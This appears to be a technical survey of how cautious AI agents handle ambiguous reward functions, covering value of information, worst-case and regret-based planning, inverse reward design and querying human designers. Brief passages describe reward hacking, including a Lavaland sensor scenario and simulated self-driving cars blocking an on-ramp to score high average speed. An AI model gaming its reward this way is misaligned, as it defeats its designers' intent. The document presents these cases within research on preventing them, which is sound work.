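# When a conservative agent can stop being conservative about reward ambiguity

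## Why caution about an unknown reward can last indefinitely

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, a reward function assigns a number to situations or courses of action according to how good they are for an agent's purpose. The agent may be a robot, a computer program or a person. Designers write reward functions, or have a program infer them from examples, with certain situations in mind, but sooner or later the agent meets a situation nobody anticipated. Reward ambiguity arises when two or more reward functions fit all the evidence so far but disagree about the new situation.

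A conservative agent responds to reward ambiguity by avoiding actions that would be bad under any reward function it still considers plausible. For example, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot that avoids every unfamiliar terrain. An agent that avoids something unfamiliar collects no evidence about it, so the ambiguity remains and the agent has the same reason to avoid it the next time. Unless something outside the agent intervenes, this will continue for as long as the agent runs.

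Whether an agent's caution lasts depends largely on the rule it uses to choose under uncertainty. Of two agents with identical beliefs, one can accept a small loss to learn more while the other refuses the same information, however small the loss. Statisticians and philosophers worked out most of the reasons between the 1920s and the 1960s, and a small example is enough to explain them.

### The unmarked path

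An agent must take one of two paths on each of 10 days. The known path is worth 1 a day. The unmarked path is worth either 3 a day, with probability 0.9, or −20 a day, with probability 0.1. Taking it once reveals which.

In a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting, a designer specifies a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a number of time steps, and a reward function r that maps every state to a number. V(π, r) is the total reward that a plan π collects under r. The walker has two candidates for r, one benign and one harmful, which assign the same rewards along the known path but different rewards along the other.

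The probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 are the agent's posterior, meaning the probabilities it gives to its hypotheses after taking the evidence D into account. Bayes's rule supplies them:

P(r | D) = P(D | r) P(r) / P(D)

Caution can persist because of the term P(D | r). Both reward functions predict the same experience on the known path, so a day spent there multiplies the weights of both hypotheses by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Even after ten thousand such days, the agent still assigns the harmful hypothesis a probability of 0.1.

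Never trying the unmarked path earns 10. Trying it on day one earns 30 if the path is good. If it is bad, the agent loses 20, returns to the known path for nine days and finishes on −11. The expected total from trying it is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (−11) = 25.9. The agent may also be able to make a query, which is a request to a human or another trusted source for information or an action. A reliable answer before day one lets the agent earn 30 if the path is good and 10 if it is bad, for an expected total of 28, minus any penalty for asking.

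The unmarked path is worth only 0.7 on an average day, less than the known path, so an agent that averaged the two reward functions and planned with the result would never take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning on expected reward amounts to planning with the mean reward function, so the uncertainty drops out of the calculation. That holds as long as the agent's plan doesn't allow for learning, but here it does. Trying the unmarked path on the first day earns 0.3 less, on average, than taking the known path. In nine cases out of ten, the agent can then earn 2 more per day than before for nine further days, so nearly all the value of trying the path comes from what the agent learns, an expected gain of 16.2.

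The value of information is the amount by which an agent expects to do better if it learns something before choosing than if it chooses now. With e for the possible answers and E for the expectation under the posterior,

value of information = Σₑ P(e) · max over π of E[V(π) | e] − max over π of E[V(π)]

For the walker this is 28 − 25.9 = 2.1, because one time in ten the answer lets the agent avoid a trial that would have set it back by 21.

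### Why a worst-case planner will not pay to find out

Worst-case planning, or maximin, dispenses with the probabilities. The agent picks the plan whose lowest value across the live hypotheses is highest:

max over π of min over r of V(π, r)

Another rule, minimax regret, uses the gap between what a plan earns under a reward function and what the best plan would have earned under it:

regret(π, r) = max over π′ of V(π′, r) − V(π, r)

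The agent then picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. With the price of a query at 0.5, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Path good | Path bad | Expected total | Worst total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never try | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Try on day one | 30 | −11 | 25.9 | −11 | 21 |
| Ask, then choose | 29.5 | 9.5 | 27.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximises expected value asks, and so does one that minimises its largest regret. The worst-case planner stays on the known path for all ten days without asking, because asking would lower its worst case from 10 to 9.5. Reducing the fee to 0.01 would not change its decision, because asking would still lower its worst case to 9.99.

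The trouble comes from the known path. If the unmarked path is bad, 10 is the most that any agent can earn, however well informed, and the planner has a guaranteed 10 already. No information can raise that guarantee and every fee lowers it. In symbols, let s be the safe plan and r⁻ the harmful reward function. Then for any plan π, including plans that begin with a query,

min over r of V(π, r) ≤ V(π, r⁻) ≤ V(s, r⁻)

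and the right-hand side is exactly what the safe plan guarantees.

Without the known path, the same planner behaves differently. Suppose it must choose between two unmarked paths and knows that one is worth 3 a day and the other −20, but not which is which. A wrong guess on day one leaves it with −20 + 27 = 7. A reliable answer guarantees 29.5 after the fee, so the planner asks. Worst-case planning combined with a safe default makes caution permanent, which is unfortunate because a safe default is among the first things a careful designer adds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when choosing a zero point for their robot's rewards. If the designer scores one action at zero under every reward function still considered possible, the worst-case planner takes that action unless the alternative scores above zero under all of them.

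Savage (1972) described this difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics*, using the example of a person about to climb a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder costs 1. Using it costs 10 in injuries if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. The person can test the ladder for free, but someone who guards against the lowest income will replace it however strongly the tests suggest that it is sound, which Savage thought absurd.

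Savage slightly overstates the case. A free and infallible test leaves the worst-case planner indifferent, since it can look, discard the ladder only if it is defective, and be no worse off in the bad case. The planner would then look if it followed a tie-breaking rule that Savage himself endorses, which is never to choose a plan if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. But the tie exists only if the test is perfect. Suppose the walker has a free test of the unmarked path that is right 99 times in 100. If the path is bad, relying on the test earns 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−11) = 9.79 on average, which is less than 10, so the worst-case planner ignores it. An agent that maximises expected value uses the test and raises its expected total from 25.9 to about 27.8.

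Savage's remedy was to apply the minimax rule to regret, which he called loss. He illustrated it with three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. The person must name the denomination of the odd coin, pays 8 for a wrong answer, and may inspect one coin for a fee of 1. There is also a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. Without inspecting a coin, the person can best limit regret by tossing a fair coin to choose the answer, for an expected regret of 4. Inspecting a coin at random and naming the opposite denomination is wrong one time in three, for an expected regret of 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, so the minimax-regret agent pays to look. A worst-case planner would not, because always naming the penny limits its worst income to −10, and the fee would lower that to −11. No choice affects the tax or the bonus, so they cancel when the minimax-regret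 agent subtracts its income from the best it could have had in each state. The worst-case planner does no such subtraction, so its choice depends only on the state in which the odd coin is a penny.

Minimax regret also ignores the probabilities. If no query is available and the walker may randomise, the rule has it try the unmarked path with probability 20/41, whether the chance of harm is one in ten or one in a million. Savage conceded this weakness using the example of a bet on whether internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970, which a person following the rule would decide by tossing a coin. He considered the rule reasonable chiefly where the largest regret is small, and he saw that easy observation tends to make it small, because the effort of observing does not usually rise with the stakes.

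Parmigiani (1992) showed that a minimax-regret agent can also place no value on an experiment that is relevant to its choice. In *Minimax and the Value of Information*, Sadler (2012) replies that the same is true of a Bayesian, and that Parmigiani's examples do not remove an important difference between the two minimax rules. In some problems no experiment has value to a worst-case planner, whereas one can always devise an experiment that a minimax-regret agent would value. The unmarked path is one of these problems.

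### The stakes decide how much certainty is enough

If the −20 becomes −1000, trying on day one earns 30 or −991, and the expected total falls to −72.1. The agent that maximises expected value now stays on the known path, as the worst-case planner does. But it would accept a fee of up to 18 to ask first, because asking is worth 28 before the fee and never trying is worth 10. With −20, it would have accepted a fee of only 2.1. An observer who sees only the cautious act can't tell which kind of planner chose it. If a reliable answer were available for a small fee, the observer could tell them apart at once, because only the agent that maximises expected value would ask.

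The probability of harm at which trying becomes worthwhile follows from the same numbers. Let p be the probability that the unmarked path is harmful and L the size of the daily harm. Trying on day one earns 30(1 − p) + (9 − L)p, and it beats 10 when

p < 20 / (L + 21)

The threshold is 20/41 (about 49%) for L = 20 and 20/1021 (about 2%) for L = 1000. An ambiguity is settled when a stated rule lets the agent act without further caution or inquiry about it. For an agent that maximises expected value, when this happens depends on the stakes.

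Suppose a passer-by who is right 80% of the time reports that the path is good. Bayes's rule lowers the probability of harm from 10% to 2.7%. If a harmful path gives a reward of −20, the agent already had enough reason to try it before the report. If it gives −1000, one report is not quite enough to justify trying it, but a second, independent report of the same quality lowers the probability to 0.7%, which is enough. The worst-case planner would still avoid the path after a hundred such reports, because the probability of the harmful hypothesis never reaches zero.

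Designers can avoid this by discarding improbable hypotheses before taking the worst case. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020) proposes an agent that considers only its most likely models of the world, taking as many as it needs to reach a chosen total probability. This lets caution end, but the cut-off depends only on probability, not on L. With a total probability of 95%, the walker would drop the harmful hypothesis after the first passer-by and set off down the path. At −1000, that plan has an expected total reward of about 2.4, compared with 10 for staying put.

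If the agent can query, asking beats trying whenever p(L + 1) exceeds the fee. With a fee of 0.5 per query, an agent facing a possible reward of −20 should try without asking only if the probability of harm is below about 2.4%. For an agent facing −1000, the threshold is about 0.05%. Between 0.05% and 2%, this second agent should try if it cannot ask, but should ask first if it can.

The threshold also depends on how much time remains. With N days left it is 2N / (2N + L + 1). For L = 20 and a single day it is 8.7%, so at a 10% chance of harm the walker should try the path on the first of ten days but not on the last. A long future normally favours finding out early, but this argument fails if the agent cannot later undo the action's effects. If a bad path traps the walker at −20 for every remaining day, the threshold is 2/23, again about 8.7%, whether ten days remain or ten thousand. The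 Heaven or Hell problem, in which one irreversible choice fixes everything that follows, is the extreme case.

### Good's theorem and its conditions

In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good gave the general argument for looking before choosing. He proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if some possible result would change the choice. Utility measures how good outcomes are, and here it can be the walker's reward. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions of the theorem to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson, and to Savage.

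Torsell sets out the proof. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act j if hypothesis i is true. An agent that chooses now gets

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

An agent that first observes one of the results E₁, E₂ and so on, and then picks the best act in the light of it, expects

Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ

By Bayes's rule, the expected value of choosing after seeing the result is Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k), where f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ. The expected value of choosing now is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, which proves that choosing after seeing the result is at least as good in expectation. The informed agent can pick a different act for each result or the same act every time, so it has every option the uninformed agent had. For the walker, the expected value is 25.9 when choosing now and 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28 when choosing after seeing the result.

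Skyrms sets out the proof's assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. Looking must not alter the thing observed or the acts available afterwards. His example of a violation comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello is supposed to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes's rule and then choose the best act, which rules out someone who expects to be brainwashed by the evidence or to misuse it. Finally, the theorem holds in Savage's form of expected utility theory, which separates acts from states of the world. It fails in evidential decision theory, where an agent judges an act partly by what the act would indicate about the world and may turn down a free look because looking would be bad news.

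Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the result to inconclusive evidence, meaning observations that only make a proposition more or less probable. Robots and passers-by mostly supply evidence of this kind.

A worst-case planner does not weigh results by their probability, so it fails the theorem's most important condition here. If it can fix its whole plan in advance, free information still cannot lower its guarantee, because the plan can be to ignore the information. But the planner loses the strict gain that Good's agent gets. That gain is an average over the results, and a gain of 20 in the good case can raise an average a lot without raising the minimum. The planner therefore will not accept any loss to get the information.

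Agents that replace a single probability with a range of probabilities lie between the two. *Can free evidence be bad? (2016)* proves that Good's theorem does not hold for them in general under the plausible decision theories for such agents, and the result depends on how the agent handles a sequence of choices. The paper favours theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require it to. One argument for permitting this comes from *When Ignorance is Bliss*, which shows that ignoring an observation is the best worst-case policy when the agent knows how likely the outcome is but nothing about how the observation bears on it. A walker who knows that one unmarked path in ten is bad, but has no idea whether the passer-by is honest, mistaken or malicious, is close to that position. These conditions do not hold if the walker knows something about the passer-by's reliability.

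### How caution can end

The most direct way for an agent's caution to end is for it to learn the truth. The walker could do this by taking a first step on the unmarked path or by asking someone reliable. A worst-case planner will do neither on its own, so its caution needs outside input to end. If someone volunteers a conclusive answer that rules out the harmful hypothesis, the planner takes the path the next morning.

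Caution can also end with the truth still unknown, once the remaining ambiguity no longer affects the choice. Suppose a walker thinks harm is 60% likely, and a hint lowers that to 40%. This is below the 49% threshold, so the walker tries the unmarked path, judging the real chance of harm worth taking. A change in the world can also make the ambiguity irrelevant. If a second marked path opens, worth 4 a day, then no reward function the walker still considers possible makes the unmarked path the best option, and the walker can stop inquiring about it.

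A trusted party can also make the decision. If a guide tells a walker to take an unmarked path, the walker can comply without learning what the path is worth, and so remain largely as uncertain as before. In michaelcohen's design, the trusted party is a mentor, a human who acts in the agent's place when the agent defers, and whose choices the agent learns from. He proves that the probability of deferring tends to zero. He also says that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act for itself, and that he does not know how useful it would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah worried that such an agent may end up always deferring. The mentor would then keep acting in the agent's place, and the agent's own caution would never end.

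## Inverse reward design: a robot that avoids every unfamiliar terrain

Alice, an engineer, is programming a robot to reach a target outdoors. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot does well in testing, but then it goes somewhere with lava. Alice hadn't considered lava, so the score her function gives it is an accident of how she built the function. A robot that followed the function exactly might drive straight in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed a robot that avoids the lava, but the same reasoning makes it avoid everything else that is new.

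### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use "proxy" for the function Alice wrote. Their robot treats the proxy as evidence about the function she intended. Alice chose a proxy that made the robot behave well where she tested it, so the robot can infer much more about what she wanted there than about what she wanted anywhere else.

The robot describes a route ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of cells of each terrain it crosses. The reward of a route is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(ξ). Let w* be the weights Alice intends, w̃ the weights she writes down, and φ̃ the average features of the routes the robot takes in training when it follows w̃. The model of Alice is

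P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

The better a proxy performs in training by Alice's own standards, the more likely she is to write it. The number β represents her skill. At zero she writes proxies at random, and at high values she nearly always finds the best one. Bayes's rule then gives the robot's posterior:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written.

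Suppose a training map has a six-step route with four steps on grass and an eight-step route entirely on dirt. Each step has a reward of −1. Alice can write a proxy reward that favors either route, and she writes the one that favors the long route. If she dislikes grass, and each grass step gives her an extra −2, the short route is worth −14 to her and the long one −8, so with β = 1 she would write this proxy 99.8% of the time. If she doesn't mind grass, the routes are worth −6 and −8, and she would write it only 12% of the time. A robot that initially thought both cases equally likely is now 89% sure that she dislikes grass.

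The same calculation doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava, as long as the prior doesn't link lava to terrain Alice tested. Neither route crosses lava, so the lava weight multiplies zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w). The robot's beliefs stay the same even if Alice's proxy includes a number for lava, because any other number would have produced the same behaviour in training.

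Z(w) is slow to compute because every term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate it from a sample of proxies or have the robot learn as if it had watched β demonstrations with average features φ̃.

### From uncertainty to caution

A wide posterior does not make the robot careful if it plans with the mean reward function, because the posterior mean for lava is the same as the prior mean. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the robot treats lava as neutral and crosses it whenever that saves a step.

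Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of weight vectors from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. It can look for the worst vector for each route as a whole:

max over ξ of min over w of w·φ(ξ)

Or it can look for the worst vector separately at each step, where sₜ is the state at step t:

max over ξ of Σₜ min over w of w·φ(sₜ)

Suppose the map has ice as well as lava, and the sample contains two vectors. One scores lava at −10 and ice at +10, and the other reverses these values. A route that crosses one cell of each totals 0 under both vectors, so the whole-route planner doesn't penalize it. The step-by-step planner uses the worst score for each cell, −10 both times, and gets a total of −20, which neither vector gives.

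The more pessimistic step-by-step planner was substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the sampling. A whole-route planner avoids every unfamiliar terrain only if a single vector in its sample assigns low reward to all of them, whereas a step-by-step planner can use a different vector for each terrain. The step-by-step planner is also easier to compute, because the robot can give each cell its lowest sampled reward and solve an ordinary Markov decision process.

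Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Shifting all the features by a constant doesn't change the choice of an agent that maximises expected reward, but it can change a worst-case planner's choice, because the shift changes the reward by a different amount under each weight vector. An option that scores zero under every vector becomes the robot's default, so the designer has to choose that option deliberately, by picking reference features c and scoring each route as w·φ(ξ) − w·c.

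If c is the features of the starting state, standing still is worth zero, so a robot that knows little about the available routes stays put. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this desirable. It is for a single dangerous trip, but over many trips it makes the robot's caution permanent. If c is the average features from training, the robot falls back on routes like those it took then. They also tried comparing each route with all the other available routes under the same weights, which roughly controls for how much reward an environment offers. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps usually still had a familiar kind of route. They expect the right choice of c to depend on the situation.

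### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where the robot moves one cell at a time. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared the share of test runs in which the cautious robot touched lava with the share for a robot that followed the proxy literally.

In two proof-of-concept conditions, the robot has direct indicators of terrain type. One condition is Alice's story, where the lava indicator is always zero in training. The other concerns reward hacking, which means scoring well on the written reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The robot has two terrain sensors that always agree in training, but on the test map one registers lava as grass and the other registers it as a target. A proxy based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the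 cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors detect.

In two harder conditions, the robot gets 50 noisy measurements from each cell instead of the indicators. The distribution of these measurements depends on the hidden terrain. Alice wants to score targets at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one condition she fits a linear function to measurements from 1,000 examples of these terrains. In the other she trains a classifier to recognise the three terrains and attaches her scores to its output.

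The cautious robot avoided lava reliably in the proof-of-concept conditions, and the results were much the same when Alice's proxy used the raw measurements. With the classifier, both robots did much worse. The classifier has no category for lava, so it has a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as a target. The cautious robot also has to find a linear function of the measurements that reproduces behaviour based on the classifier's labels, and work out where that function is unreliable.

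The measure counts only contact with lava. A robot that never left its starting cell would have scored perfectly, so the experiment doesn't show how much caution hurts the robot's performance on its task.

### A threshold for dropping the worst case

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) also measures the downside of caution and gives its robot an explicit rule for when to stop assuming the worst. The robot learns from a human driver rather than from a written proxy reward. In a simulated 3-D village, a person drove it almost entirely on asphalt, in an area with some grass but no mud. The robot then had to cross areas with mud.

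For each terrain, the robot computes the entropy of its beliefs about the terrain's weight, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means every value is equally likely. If the entropy is at least 1 − ε, the robot gives the terrain the lowest weight the designers allow. Otherwise, it uses the expected weight and treats the ambiguity as settled. Ellis and colleagues set ε to 0.01, so the robot used the lowest weight only when the entropy was at least 0.99.

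| Reward learning | Time in mud, scenarios 1 / 2 / 3 | Path length, scenarios 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 21% / 0% / 0% | 336 / 436 / 455 |
| Bayesian, informed prior | 6% / 0% / 0% | 343 / 431 / 493 |
| Baseline that ignores uncertainty | 31% / 17% / 90% | 327 / 267 / 465 |

In the second scenario, avoiding the mud made the route more than 60% longer. The detour was worthwhile only if the mud was dangerous, and the robot had no way to find out whether it was.

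The worst-case part of the rule did not affect these results. The entropy for mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, both below the threshold, so the robot treated mud as settled even though it had never seen it. It avoided mud anyway because the allowed weights were −2, −1, 0 and 1, which average −0.5 before any evidence. A range centred on zero would have removed most of that protection. Raising ε to 0.05 makes the worst-case part apply to mud, but with the uniform prior it then applies to grass as well. Entropy also doesn't reflect the stakes, since it would be the same if the lowest weight were −2,000 instead of −2.

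### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Gold was also absent from training, so some sampled weight vector will assign it a very low reward. They expected to solve this with follow-up queries to the designer, using the posterior to choose what to ask about.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea with a program that buys plane tickets. Alice dislikes high prices, stopovers and overnight flights. She adjusts her reward function until the program picks the right ticket from a training set, a nonstop flight for $7, without noticing that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. From this proxy, the program can infer that the $7 ticket is the best in the set, but not how she would rank the others. So it offers her two reward functions that both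 ignore stopovers. One would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice picks the second, and the program learns that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

Each query is a small set of reward functions, and Alice picks the one whose behaviour she likes best. The program updates its posterior with the 2017 model of the designer, except that Z(w) now sums over only the functions in the query, so it takes little computation. Restricting her options makes Alice compare behaviours that are all less than ideal. Asking for the best of n possible proxies has n possible answers, whereas pairwise questions can recover the whole ranking, one of up to n! possible orders.

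The program selects the query Q with the largest expected information gain, where H is entropy, D is the evidence so far and a is Alice's answer:

gain(Q) = H(a | Q, D) − E[H(a | Q, r*)]

The first term is high when the program can't predict her answer. The second removes the unpredictability that comes from her own inconsistency, which would remain even if the program knew her true reward function r*. Unlike the value of information, information gain counts an answer as useful even if the answer would never change a choice. It also differs from choosing questions by how much regret they could prevent.

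Mindermann and colleagues also designed feature queries, in which the program fixes most of the weights and Alice sets the rest, perhaps with sliders. They tested both kinds of query on the flight task and a navigation task, with a million candidate reward functions, up to 20 queries and a simulated Alice. As few as five small, randomly chosen queries led to better choices in new environments than the original method did, and actively chosen queries did better still. The program often recovered the true reward function exactly. However, the simulated Alice made errors of exactly the kind and at exactly the rate that the program assumed, and nobody has shown that the method would work as well with real designers.

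These queries resolve the ambiguity about overnight flights but not about lava. Mindermann and colleagues state that their method cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from training. Alice judges each reward function by the routes it produces on the training map, and none of those routes crosses lava, so the lava weight still doesn't affect the calculation, however many questions she answers about that map. Their program also plans with the mean of its posterior, so it isn't conservative while the ambiguity remains.

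### Asking about the places where the robot works

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses both problems. The robot stores the environments it meets in use until it has a batch. It then selects a query of five reward functions, computes the route each function would produce in each stored environment, and has the designer pick the best function for each environment. It updates its posterior after every answer and carries it over to the next batch. The robot has to see lava before it can learn the lava weight this way, but it doesn't have to drive into it. Some of the computed routes in an environment with lava may cross the lava, and the designer's answers then provide evidence about its weight.

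Between batches the robot plans cautiously. In some experiments it assigns each cell the lowest reward given by any of 10 or 100 sampled weight vectors. In others it uses the average reward minus a multiple of the variance. Liampas sets no threshold at which a terrain counts as safe, so the planner's settings determine when the robot enters one.

These settings matter a lot on the previous section's unmarked path, which is worth 3 or −20 a day against 1 on the known path. At a 10% chance of harm, a planner that draws 10 samples has a 35% chance of drawing no harmful one, in which case it takes the path. With 100 samples, that chance is about 1 in 38,000. At a 1% chance of harm, the planner misses the danger 90% of the time with 10 samples and 37% with 100. The 2017 robot also samples, so its caution can also end because of which samples it happens to draw. A planner that subtracts the variance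 from the expected reward, with a weight of 1, takes the path only when the chance of harm is below about 0.4%.

Subtracting variance can make the robot avoid a terrain that even a worst-case planner would choose. Suppose a terrain is worth either 2 or 100, with equal probability, and both values beat the known path. Its average of 51 minus its variance of 2,401 is −2,350, so the robot stays away. Liampas calls the general problem "blindness to success" and notes that, with a large enough penalty on variance, a robot might prefer an action that is certain to be harmful.

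In the experiments, the single-environment method came close to optimal after about 50 queries but never identified the reward function completely. The batch method identified it after six queries with five environments per batch, and after one query with ten. These query counts understate the designer's work, because the designer answers each batch query once for every environment, which meant 30 answers in the first case and 10 in the second. When Liampas had the designer give one answer for a whole batch, the posterior no longer converged.

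Of the four cautious planners, the one that subtracted the variance once had the best balance of reward and certainty. While the posterior was wide, this planner earned much less than one that ignored risk. The gap closed abruptly when the robot became almost sure of the true reward function, which was also when ignoring risk became optimal.

Liampas also simulated unfamiliar terrain in six batches, each introducing features that had been zero in all earlier batches. With two queries per batch and five environments, the robot performed optimally after about 40 answers. The 40th answer comes at the end of the fourth batch, before the last new features have appeared. This is odd if nobody can infer the weight of an unseen feature. It may be because Mindermann and colleagues, whose code Liampas modified, use a finite list of randomly drawn weight vectors as candidates. Enough evidence about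 familiar features can eliminate all but one vector, which also includes weights for features that haven't appeared yet. A real robot could not rely on this, because a designer's intentions don't come from a list.

Liampas wrote the paper alone as a fellowship project and names no journal or conference in it. The only outside assessment mentioned is from Mindermann, who evaluated the idea and supplied the code. The answers came from a program with access to the true reward function, and Liampas points out that a person would struggle to judge a reward function from its weights alone.

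### Repairing a reward by comparison

Research from 2025 and 2026 has used both the caution and the questions, mainly to prevent reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still plans for many reward functions at once. It trains an agent against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, unlike methods that rely on human interaction. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens an agent's learning wherever the proxy is likely to differ greatly from the true reward.

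*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses human feedback to correct the proxy, and drops the assumption that the proxy works well in training. In one of its test cases, a proxy that rewards high average speed leads self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp so nobody else can merge. The method trains an agent on the proxy and has a person compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, a known way of behaving that need not be very good. It uses these comparisons to learn a correction to add to the proxy, mostly by lowering the reward for behaviour the person rejected. It then retrains the agent and repeats the process. Because the agent has to misbehave before anyone can correct it, the method is acceptable in a simulator but not for a real robot near lava.

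Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if retraining with this method leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, the agent performs at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the person compares every pair of possible trajectories from the two policies and makes no errors. It does not show that the corrected reward function is the true one.

In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world, all with simulated answers, the method matched or beat every alternative tested. But in the insulin simulation, performance eventually got worse when an agent trained on the repaired reward function for longer than agents had trained during the repair.

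## Questions to a human about rewards and side effects

Active inverse reward design picks questions by how much the answers would reveal about the reward function. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) takes the same approach to comparisons between pairs of trajectories. But an agent that only needs a good plan can skip questions whose answers wouldn't change that plan, and two lines of research show how to identify them. In both, a person answers before the agent acts, so the agent doesn't have to learn by trying something dangerous.

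### Rewards known only within bounds

A designer who can't give the exact reward for an action can often give a range. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier built a method on such ranges in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, which they presented in 2009. Let R be the set of all reward functions within the designer's bounds. The agent computes the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret(π, r) has the same meaning as in the first section:

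MMR(R) = min over π of max over r in R of regret(π, r)

The agent then asks a bound query, such as whether the reward for an action in some state is at least b. If the answer is yes, b becomes the new lower bound, and if it is no, b becomes the new upper bound. The agent recomputes its plan and repeats this until the maximum regret falls below a preset tolerance. The plan's value is then within that tolerance of the best possible plan's value under every reward function that fits the answers.

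Suppose the walker from the first section knows only that the unmarked path is worth between −20 and 3 a day. The known path is worth 1, and the walker must fix a plan for all ten days in advance. The plan may be randomised. If the path is really worth 3, and each question asks about the midpoint of the remaining range, the answers have this effect:

| Question | Answer | Remaining range | Smallest maximum regret |
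|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | −20 to 3 | 18.3 |
| At least −8.5? | Yes | −8.5 to 3 | 16.5 |
| At least −2.75? | Yes | −2.75 to 3 | 13.0 |
| At least 0.125? | Yes | 0.125 to 3 | 6.1 |
| At least 1.5625? | Yes | 1.5625 to 3 | 0 |

After four answers, the walker still doesn't know what the path is worth, but every remaining value is higher than 1, so it takes the path every day. If the path is really worth −20, the first answer is no, which leaves only values below 1, so the walker stays on the known path and asks nothing else.

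The plan with the smallest maximum regret can be unsafe. Before asking any questions, a walker following it takes the unmarked path on about 9% of days, because never taking it risks a regret of 20. An agent that must avoid harm therefore has to finish asking questions before it acts. With a tolerance of 10, the walker would stop after three questions and take the unmarked path about 70% of the time, without knowing whether it is better than the known one.

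Regan and Boutilier compared ways of choosing the next question. The simplest is to ask about the midpoint of the reward with the widest range, but this can waste questions. Suppose there is also a quarry path, worth between −100 and 0 a day. Nobody should take it, because even its best value is below 1. But its range is wider than the unmarked path's, so the walker's first three questions are about the quarry, as are six of the ten it needs to settle on a plan.

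The other rule, which they call the current-solution strategy, weights each range by how often a relevant plan would collect that reward:

score(s, a) = (upper bound − lower bound) × max(x(s, a), x′(s, a))

x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent's current plan takes action a in state s, and x′(s, a) is the same quantity for the plan that would make the agent regret its choice most. Neither plan visits the quarry, so the quarry's score is zero and the walker asks only the four useful questions. Regan and Boutilier found that eliciting rewards by regret led to near-optimal plans without specifying the whole reward function precisely.

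Unlike the entropy threshold that Ellis and colleagues used, the stopping rule takes account of the stakes, because regret is measured in the same units as reward. But like other uses of minimax regret, the rule ignores probabilities.

Computing minimax regret is also hard for large problems. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), Regan and Boutilier sped it up by using only nondominated policies, meaning those that are optimal under at least one reward function within the bounds. There are often too many nondominated policies for this to help much, so in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* they added and removed policies as answers came in. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2011), they developed methods for rewards that are a sum of separate parts and tested them on assistive technology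 and on computer systems that manage themselves.

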